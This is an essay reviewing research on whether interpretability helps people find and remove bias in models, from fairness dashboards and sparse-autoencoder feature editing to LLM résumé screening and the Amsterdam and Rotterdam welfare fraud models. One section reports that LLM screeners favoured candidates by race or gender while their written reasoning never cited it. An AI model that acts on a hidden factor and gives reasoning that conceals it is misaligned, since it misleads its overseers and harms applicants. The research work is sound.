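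Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. Neither understanding the measures nor working in human resources predicted success. Successful participants were somewhat younger and spent longer on the tasks. Since the group tasks took less than 17 minutes on average, people might well improve with more time.

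Finding the cause of a bias was harder. Verheyden and colleagues built a page for this, with a diagram of how the candidates' characteristics were related, but only ten people used it when asked what might have caused the bias they had found. Two of the seven people who called it the most helpful part of the dashboard could not interpret it correctly. The dashboard therefore has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as any test that compares outcomes by group. The study didn't compare the dashboard with an ordinary explanation or with no dashboard, so it can't show how much the dashboard improved on either.

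Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to prisoners whose profiles came from the COMPAS data, adjusted so that criminal history no longer differed by race or sex. Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with recommendations from an AI, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The chart showed how much more often the AI was right about one race than the other when it recommended denying parole, and how much each input contributed to that difference.

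For each person, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between black and white prisoners, and between men and women. The gaps were much smaller with the charts. But people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. The bottom row of the table shows the average gap that would appear if people had no bias and were right about 60% of the time for every group, which is close to their actual accuracy.

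| Percentage points | Alone | AI recommendations | Recommendations and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone would explain the whole improvement. The gap by sex fell about as much as the gap by race, although the charts were only about race. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not affect the results, but their figures suggest otherwise. They claim more in their title than the experiment can support.

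The other results give little sign of a benefit. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, not a significant difference, so the charts did not clearly reduce automation bias. Ease-of-use ratings fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. The researchers had generated both the recommendations and the charts artificially, and the recommendations were right only half the time. Nobody could have used a chart to work out which advice to reject, so a chart based on a real model's errors might be more useful.

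None of these experiments directly compares people who see a model's logic with people who see its outcomes by group. The loan study by Goyal and colleagues comes closest, because it told some participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, a simple outcome test. In the college condition, as in the earlier career-gap example, neither that information nor the explanation was enough on its own to make people rate the model as significantly less fair. They did so when they had both, or when they also learned which colleges were women's colleges.

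### What is likely to hold for engineers

The difficulty with proxies is the finding most likely to apply to engineers too, because the chart doesn't show them each college's share of women either. Engineers are more likely to suspect a proxy and can look up that share, but they still have to think of doing so.

Engineers may be less vulnerable to irrelevant detail. Most would know that 93.7% accuracy means little until they compare it with the accuracy of predicting a pass for everyone. Still, many of the practitioners Kaur and colleagues surveyed cited performance figures when explaining why a model was ready to deploy, so training may not make people immune. In the dashboard study, people who were more familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the tool much better (a correlation of 0.51), but familiarity was only weakly correlated with test scores, and the correlation was not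 significant (0.20). This is only limited evidence about experts, but it is consistent with the confidence of Kaur's data scientists.

The apartment experiments apply more to an engineer who reviews misclassified cases one at a time, with a panel of coefficients beside each, than to one who reads the coefficients first and then builds cases to test them. An engineer reviewing case by case could miss an odd input, just as the participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the fault easily by starting with the coefficients, and their experiments offer no reason to hide the coefficients from an engineer who does the same.

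The drop in trust that Kaufman and colleagues found may be less common in practice, because their model used sex as an input and engineers often remove protected attributes before training. Participants also trusted decisions more when they agreed with them. This is more worrying, because engineers have opinions about who deserves a loan too, and usually want their model to succeed. We can only guess whether this affects engineers' judgement as much as it did the participants'.

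The results about following a model's advice apply least to engineers. When explanations led Goyal's participants to accept fewer women, the harm came from decisions about individual applicants, which engineers rarely make. Noticing the unfairness would be more useful to an engineer, who could change the model.

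## Removing bias by editing a model's internal features

An engineer who finds a harmful term in a glass-box model can delete it, as Caruana and colleagues could with the asthma term. The closest equivalent in a neural network is an internal feature. Researchers have tried to remove social bias by finding the features responsible for it and switching them off.

### Choosing features by their word clouds

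In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used crowd workers' judgments to decide which features to disconnect in small networks that sort texts into two classes. Each network had 30 features just before its output, and each feature reacted to certain phrases of two to four words. The researchers drew a word cloud of those phrases for every feature. Ten workers chose the class each cloud fitted, or answered that it could be either. If the majority's choice differed from the class the network used the feature for, the researchers disconnected the feature. They then retrained the last layer on the original data.

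One task was to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses'. The networks had learned to use gender, so they often misclassified female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons. The workers voted to remove about 11 of the 30 features. The gap between the sexes in false positive rates (surgeons classified as nurses) fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

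The workers had voted to keep some features that combined gender with the job, in phrases such as "his surgical expertise", because surgery is relevant to being a surgeon. One annotator then went through the word clouds again and removed every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. Bias fell further, and the networks' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

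The second task was to detect abusive posts, using a dataset that led networks to label harmless posts about women as abusive. The researchers removed 12 features based on the workers' votes, and gender bias went up, both on this dataset and on a second one used only for testing. Again, many features mixed gendered words with abusive ones, in phrases such as "these girls are terrible". The workers could reasonably call such phrases abusive, so those features stayed. Retraining then probably gave them more weight, because the last layer had fewer other features to use, but the researchers did not test this.

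A stricter rule, called "brutal", removed every feature involving gendered words, even those that also detected abuse, which eliminated 18 of the 30 features. Bias then fell on both datasets, except for the false positive measure on the second, which hardly changed. The F1 scores fell by 4% and 1%.

The workers had judged whether each feature was relevant, but a feature, like a proxy, can be both relevant and biased. The word clouds also could not have shown that the first round of edits had made the abuse detector worse. The researchers discovered this by comparing its errors for men and women.

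FIND worked better when the faulty features were plainly irrelevant to the task. On the Christianity and atheism texts that Ribeiro and colleagues used, many of the networks' prominent words for atheism were again people's names, such as Keith and Gregg. Removing about 14 features raised the F1 score on separately collected web pages from 0.731 to 0.799, but lowered it on the original source from 0.853 to 0.828. People can see without a warning that "Keith" has nothing to do with atheism, whereas the instructions for the gender tasks had firmly told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence.

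### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed features

Mixed features are common because a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder, the second network with a dictionary of patterns described earlier, tries to separate them. It takes the activations at one point in the original network, h, and converts them into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. From that list it rebuilds the activations as closely as it can:

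z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

In the standard version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training picks the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second part penalises the autoencoder for using many dictionary entries at once, and α sets the balance between the two. Each column of W₂ is one dictionary entry, or sparse feature, and z records how strongly each feature is present in a given text. Training needs no labels, because people name the features afterwards.

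Take an invented network with two units. Suppose the dictionary has an entry (1, 0) for women and an entry (0.6, 0.8) for nursing. A female nurse's biography produces the activations (5, 4), which the autoencoder breaks down as

(5, 4) = 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

Setting the first entry to zero leaves (3, 4), which is exactly the nursing part. Switching off the original network's first unit instead would leave (0, 4), removing most of the signal for "woman" but also much of the signal for "nurse".

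Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as there were activations to describe, but the dictionaries still failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. Engineers can't use the dictionaries to read anything in that remainder, including any bias.

### A classifier that could not tell gender from profession

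Marks and colleagues used their dictionaries to remove a classifier's reliance on gender, with a method they named SHIFT. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To make the problem as hard as possible, they trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could get every answer right by learning the person's profession, sex or both. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

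SHIFT has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each sparse feature affects the classifier's answers. The effect is the change in the classifier's error if the feature's activation, a, becomes zero. Trying this for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated it as (0 − a) × slope, where the slope is how fast the error changes with the activation. They averaged the slope over ten points between zero and a. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.
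2. Read those features. The researchers looked at passages that activated each one most, and at the words whose probabilities changed most without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted feminine language in biographies of women.
3. Set the 55 features to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier on the original biased biographies.

The table gives the results on the balanced biographies. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's sex, where 50% means the answer no longer depends on sex. The worst group is the one of the four groups that the classifier got wrong most often.

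| | Profession correct | Answer matches sex | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 sparse features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
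| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT easily beat the concept bottleneck, a rival method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches each of a set of concepts. Choosing features by reading them also worked as well overall as choosing them with labelled balanced data, and 13 percentage points better for the worst group. The researchers tried to read ordinary neurons in the same way but gave up because essentially none of them made sense. These results are some of the best evidence that making a network readable can help people repair it.

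However, Marks and colleagues did not test their claim that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unwanted signal beforehand. They had planted the gender signal themselves, so they knew what to expect in the 67 features. Known signals were also the easier case in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. A better test would give the features to someone who knew only that the classifier was supposed to recognise professors and nurses. That person might well notice that most of the features were about women and men, but a less familiar signal would be easier to miss.

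SHIFT is meant for engineers who only have data in which gender perfectly predicts profession, but they need counterexamples to confirm that the edit worked. They might collect a few hundred biographies of male nurses and female professors for testing, which is easier than collecting enough to train on.

The balanced test was also easier because sex and profession were unrelated in it, so the classifier could ignore sex without losing accuracy. If the outcome really is more common in one group, Smola and Smola's limit applies, and removing all information about group membership reduces accuracy.

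### Larger models and automatic judges

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the second step by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the features. They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (accuracy after editing − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

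By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, before retraining. In the automated version, editing also improved biased classifiers on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with a person's, and it sometimes rated features as unrelated to a concept when they were related. The researchers also tried picking features by their influence on a classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal. This was much faster, and they found it a good substitute for the original method. But it requires labels for that signal, so someone must already have identified the bias.

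Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, compared SHIFT with a method called CircuitLasso. SHIFT estimates what would happen without each feature. CircuitLasso instead fits a regression that predicts the answer from the features, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest coefficients and picks out those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds of computing and SHIFT took 908, although neither figure includes the time people spent reading features.

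Each cell below gives the share of professions identified correctly, first overall and then for the worst group. The Pythia results for SHIFT are the same as in the 2024 paper, so the new evidence is in the Gemma columns.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9%, 24.4% | 69.6%, 4.1% | 70.8%, 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3%, 67.7% | 90.1%, 86.8% | 94.7%, 91.5% |
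| Classifier limited to a few sparse features | 84.0%, 70.0% | 90.5%, 87.5% | 95.0%, 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5%, 76.0% | 72.8%, 43.7% | 77.1%, 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5%, 75.8% | 77.5%, 50.5% | 81.5%, 69.8% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1%, 89.0% | 94.2%, 92.4% | 96.0%, 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2%, 88.7% | 95.1%, 92.9% | 96.9%, 91.5% |

On the larger models, switching off features was far from enough by itself. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT nearly eliminated the dependence on gender, with answers matching the person's sex 51.6% of the time. But the classifier then got more than a quarter of the professions wrong, apparently because its weights were suited to the features that had been removed. Retraining fixed this, even though the training data were as biased as before. The simpler methods also did well on these models. On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT with retraining was 1.3 percentage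 points better than the concept bottleneck overall and 1.2 points worse for the worst group, so having people read through dozens of features brought little benefit there.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers already use language models to screen applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well editing a model's internal features reduces bias in this screening. They gave models real résumés from people in information technology, changing the names to suggest that the same candidate was black or white, male or female, and compared how often each model recommended an interview. Because only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, real differences in qualifications between groups can't explain a gap in these recommendations.

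All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With little other context, this seemed to work, with gaps close to zero. But when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gaps returned. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first removed those gaps, but gaps returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points.

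The gaps always favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that hiring bias had reversed direction between model generations. Only one of the 14 favoured names that suggest a white person. An engineer who relied on older findings and tried to compensate by favouring black applicants would therefore make many newer models more biased.

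Karvonen and Marks's edit makes no assumption about the direction of the bias. It works as follows at each layer of the model:

- Run the model on artificial texts, separate from the résumés, that differ in the race of the person described. Average the activations for each race.
- Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by how much that activation usually varies. After rescaling to length 1, this gives a direction, u, that corresponds to race.
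- Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
- While the model reads a résumé, move its activations, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of the activations along the race direction. If the two groups' averages are 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every candidate to 1, whatever the name on the résumé. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits to every word at every layer.

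After the researchers edited four open models, the gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when college was a proxy for race. When the résumés contained no names but mentioned an alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Editing the race direction greatly reduced this gap, although the researchers had found the direction using texts that never relied on colleges. Earlier edits by Nguyen and Tan had only about halved racial bias and transferred poorly from one prompt to another.

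On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 percentage points after the edit, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, and the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings where the models had not been biased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

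This is the strongest result for fixing bias by editing a model's internals, but it depends little on anyone understanding the model, because the engineer never reads a feature or an explanation. The method needs access to the activations and labelled examples of each group, and it calculates the edit from them. An employer who rents a commercial model usually can't access its activations, so only the developer could make this edit. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two races and two sexes, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. To correct a bias against, say, older applicants, someone would have to suspect it and build a new set of examples.

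### What the models' written reasoning discloses

Language models offer another kind of transparency because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read that reasoning without special tools. If a model wrote that it was rejecting an applicant because of race, the bias would be obvious.

Karvonen and Marks searched for keywords in the reasoning of models in the conditions where they were biased, and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender as a reason for a decision. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained for extended reasoning, in a setting where it favored black and female candidates for interviews by 10 to 11 percentage points. Changing the name reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning in those cases never mentioned race or gender as a factor. An engineer reading these justifications one by one would have found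 ordinary comments about qualifications.

Some models do mention race or gender in their reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same résumés, paired with job descriptions. It counted a bias as hidden only if the reasoning cited the characteristic in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. Even a statement that gender was "not a factor" counted as citing it. Several models mentioned race or gender too often for that bias to count as hidden, but every model still showed a hidden bias by race or gender. These biases were mostly worth 3 to 5 percentage points and again favoured women and black candidates.

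Their method also found biases that nobody had listed. A language model reads 30 of the inputs and suggests characteristics that might affect the decisions. The program then creates two versions of each application, with and without the characteristic, and checks whether decisions change more often in one direction than chance would explain. In hiring, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish. Across the loan and university tasks, the researchers found effects of English proficiency and formal writing. Some of these may be legitimate reasons for a decision, and for about a third of all the biases detected, the 95% confidence interval included zero. But the program can suggest biases to test without access to the model's insides, and supporters of SHIFT hope readable features will do the same job.

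Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Features with the right name and the wrong effect

Attempts to remove stereotypes from general language models have had mixed results. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), switching off individual neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 did not significantly reduce stereotyped output. The paper suggests that each neuron represents several unrelated concepts and predicts that sparse features would work much better.

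Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, searched three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters for sparse features that were more active when a question ended with a stereotyped answer than with the alternative. One question was about a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a cab by phone, and the stereotyped answer was that the grandfather was uncomfortable with the phone. Of 139 features that already had a written description, 123 matched the social category in question, such as age or disability, so by that standard the features were readable.

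When Tumurchuluun and colleagues switched off a single feature, measured bias sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Only 6% to 18% of the features tested had a similar effect across languages, and none had a similar effect across social categories. So an engineer who removed an age stereotype in English couldn't assume that the edit had also removed it in Spanish, or that the same edit would reduce disability bias. Larger edits might be more reliable, though, since this study switched off one feature at a time, while SHIFT removed 55 together.

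They also found that stereotypes were easiest to detect in the middle layers but had the most influence on the output in the last layer, a gap of 36% to 53% of the model's depth. An engineer who edits where a stereotype is easiest to detect may therefore miss the layer where it most affects the output. SHIFT partly avoids this problem by ranking features by their effect, and Karvonen and Marks avoid it by editing every layer.

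Editing more features at once also has risks. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites research in which setting features to zero failed to make models forget a topic, and changing many features together had side effects at least as bad as those of existing methods. It also warns that reducing one bias can amplify another. An engineer who checks only the targeted bias would miss this.

Bias tests can be unreliable. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) altered photographs in ways unrelated to the sex of the person shown, then measured the gender bias of models that interpret images. Slightly blurring the background or hiding a tenth of the objects changed some bias scores by up to 175%. Women and men appear in different surroundings in these photographs, so the scores partly reflect the surroundings. An engineer could mistake such a change for a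 successful repair. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when these details are altered.

Pairs of résumés that differ only in the name largely avoid this problem, but the prompt around them still limits how informative they are.

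## Public systems opened to inspection, and engineers' accounts of their work

Once a model is used on real people, engineers can compare its decisions with what investigators later find. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and then gave journalists access to the model and its test results. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has examined such systems in five European countries. Smart Check was a glass-box model, and its builders also tested its outcomes by group, so the case gives some idea of what engineers can find by inspecting a model and what they can find by testing its outcomes.

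### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications among them.

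The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The team left out sex and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The team also dropped age and several other variables after criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council still wanted the city to abandon the experiment.

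The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56. The training data had two problems. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively. If they had been quicker to suspect migrants, the model could learn to flag migrants more often too.

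### One model, four measures

Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, and 177 of those flags were wrong. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, and 137 were wrong. So a non-Dutch person was more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. A city that looked only at the second comparison could have concluded the model was biased against the Dutch.

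The measures give different results because the labels differ between the groups. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the fraction of applications that were in order, which was 40% for non-Dutch and 53% for Dutch applicants. Staff had therefore judged 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to be worth investigating. Rates that high suggest that the cases came from past investigations rather than from applicants in general. If staff wrongly labelled some migrants' applications as suspicious, some of the model's "correct" flags were also wrong, and the 33.33% figure is too low.

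Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that the burden of wrongful investigations would fall evenly on each group. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that rate a measure of the model's efficiency more than of harm to vulnerable people. But even if the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

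### How the team found the bias

In May 2022, the city's analytics team ran the first model and found it was biased against migrants and men. The team tested it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

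The team found all this by counting errors for each group. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center describes anyone noticing the bias in the model's curves, though someone may have suspected it without recording it. Like the career-gap penalty in the invented hiring model, the bias would have been hard to see in the curves, because a curve for assets can look reasonable and doesn't show how many of the people at each point are migrants. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), published the same month, warned that models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check used neither.

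The readable form could still have helped the team trace the source of the bias, as the formula did in the hiring example. The team could have compared the two groups' average values on each of the 15 curves, then asked whether the feature that contributed most was worth keeping. Neither account reports such a comparison. The team changed the training data, a remedy that would have worked the same way on an opaque model.

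The team also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

A readable model did not lead these engineers to skip the outcome test. But Amsterdam had unusually strong reasons to run one. The Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government had resigned over it in 2021. Engineers under less scrutiny might skip the test.

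### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the team gave some training cases more influence than others. Among applications worth investigating, it increased the weight of those from people with a Western nationality and reduced the weight of the rest, from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that were in order, it did the reverse.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose staff labelled 40 of 100 past Western cases and 60 of 100 past non-Western cases as worth investigating.

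| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| In order | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

After weighting, half of each group is labelled worth investigating. A feature that only separates Western from non-Western applicants no longer helps to predict the label, so the model is less likely to learn to use it as a proxy. The engineers need to know each person's nationality to set the weights, even though the finished model never receives it.

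In testing, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and the model seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, said the team could continue "because it was fair". His confidence came from an outcome test the model had passed, not from an explanation of how the model worked.

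The test covered only the groups the city had thought of, which did not include parents. When Lighthouse Reports checked parents, it found that the first model had wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and that reweighting had made the difference larger. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes.

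### The pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city promised that staff would monitor the model for fairness during the pilot. The entry also described written instructions and training to prevent automation bias. An employee would first check whether any application the model flagged deserved an investigation.

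The biases had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more people for investigation than before, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But the team could not say definitely that it did not discriminate, and in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although it had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals and had not corrected it.

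The city last changed the model's entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025. The entry describes the model as out of use but still lists as an advantage that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot found otherwise, but someone who relied on the register would not learn this.

### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established the cause. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off score that was too low, which is unsurprising given how many of the training cases were suspicious. Raising the cut-off would have been an easy fix. But a low cut-off doesn't readily explain why the wrongful flags moved from one group to another. Nor does the unusual training data, since the first model had the same data and the opposite bias.

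Reweighting may have overcorrected. That could explain the reversal by nationality, since the team had lowered the influence of suspicious non-Western cases. It explains the reversal by sex less well, because the team did not reweight cases by sex.

Another possibility is drift, since more than a year passed between the last application in the earlier test and the pilot, and the applicants may have changed. Checking this would require comparing the 15 features between the two periods, separately for each group.

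The labels may also have changed. A flag counted as wrongful if an employee reviewed the application and decided it didn't deserve investigation, so a stricter or more lenient employee could change the model's error rates even if the model stayed the same. Women and Dutch nationals received more wrongful flags from both the model in the pilot and the caseworkers. Perhaps staff cleared these groups more readily, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. But staff also judged the flags in the earlier test, which showed the opposite pattern, so their standards would have to have changed between the test and the pilot.

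Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference among 1,600 people would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. The first model wrongly flagged a smaller share than that of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. However, the reversal affected most of the groups that Lighthouse Reports examined, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern.

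Engineers could narrow this down by comparing the share of each group that the same model flagged before and during the pilot. A fixed model with a fixed cut-off can only flag a different share if the applicants' features have changed. If the shares stayed the same and only the number of flags judged wrong had changed, engineers would next check the labels. Having caseworkers screen the same applications independently would also have helped. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

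### Rotterdam's opaque model

Rotterdam used a very different model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports obtained the version from 2020 and 2021, which combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, too many for anyone to understand the model by reading them. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores each year.

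The trees were unreadable, but people could read the list of inputs, and it was enough to raise suspicion. In April 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased outcomes, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The auditors could say only that bias was possible, but Lighthouse Reports later measured it.

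The journalists made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores then had to come from the change in listed sex. They did the same for other inputs and combinations of inputs, counting how many people scored above the city's cut-off for the riskiest 10%.

| Change | How much more likely the model was to flag someone |
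|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

A simple comparison of groups would have understated the penalty for being a woman that this test revealed. Among real people in the data, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only sex, the difference was almost 0.02. Other characteristics of the women, perhaps better Dutch, had partly hidden the penalty. In artificial data designed to resemble the real records, the model flagged men slightly more often overall, even though being a woman still raised a person's score. An engineer who looked only at those flag rates would have thought the model penalised men.

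The city had also seen from its own ranking of the inputs that age had nearly three times the influence of the next one. Younger people got higher scores, yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, where a representative sample would have included about 880. The ranking alone doesn't show that the model treated young people unfairly. But an engineer who followed it up by counting the young people in the training data would have discovered that the model had learned about them from very few examples.

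Rotterdam did test its model to some extent. The city said that internal checks had found bias, that it had changed the selection of inputs four times, and that it suspended the model because it could not remove the bias. The model's code also contained a script for a similar check, which tested whether the high-risk group had too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city's handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

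The journalists did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could measure whom the model flagged but not whether those flags were wrong. They also had only the training data, in which about half the people had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with Amsterdam's false positives.

### What two cities can show

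Amsterdam's experience shows that a model isn't necessarily safe just because its form is readable and its inputs include no protected attributes. It doesn't show that reading the model's curves is useless, because no second team used the same data with an opaque model for comparison. In Rotterdam, much of the model's harm came through inputs that anyone could have questioned after seeing the list of inputs.

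Amsterdam caught the first model's bias before it affected anyone, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Amsterdam's thorough outcome test before launch is the simplest explanation for the difference, but Amsterdam also started later, after a national scandal, and chose far fewer inputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of testing or of readability.

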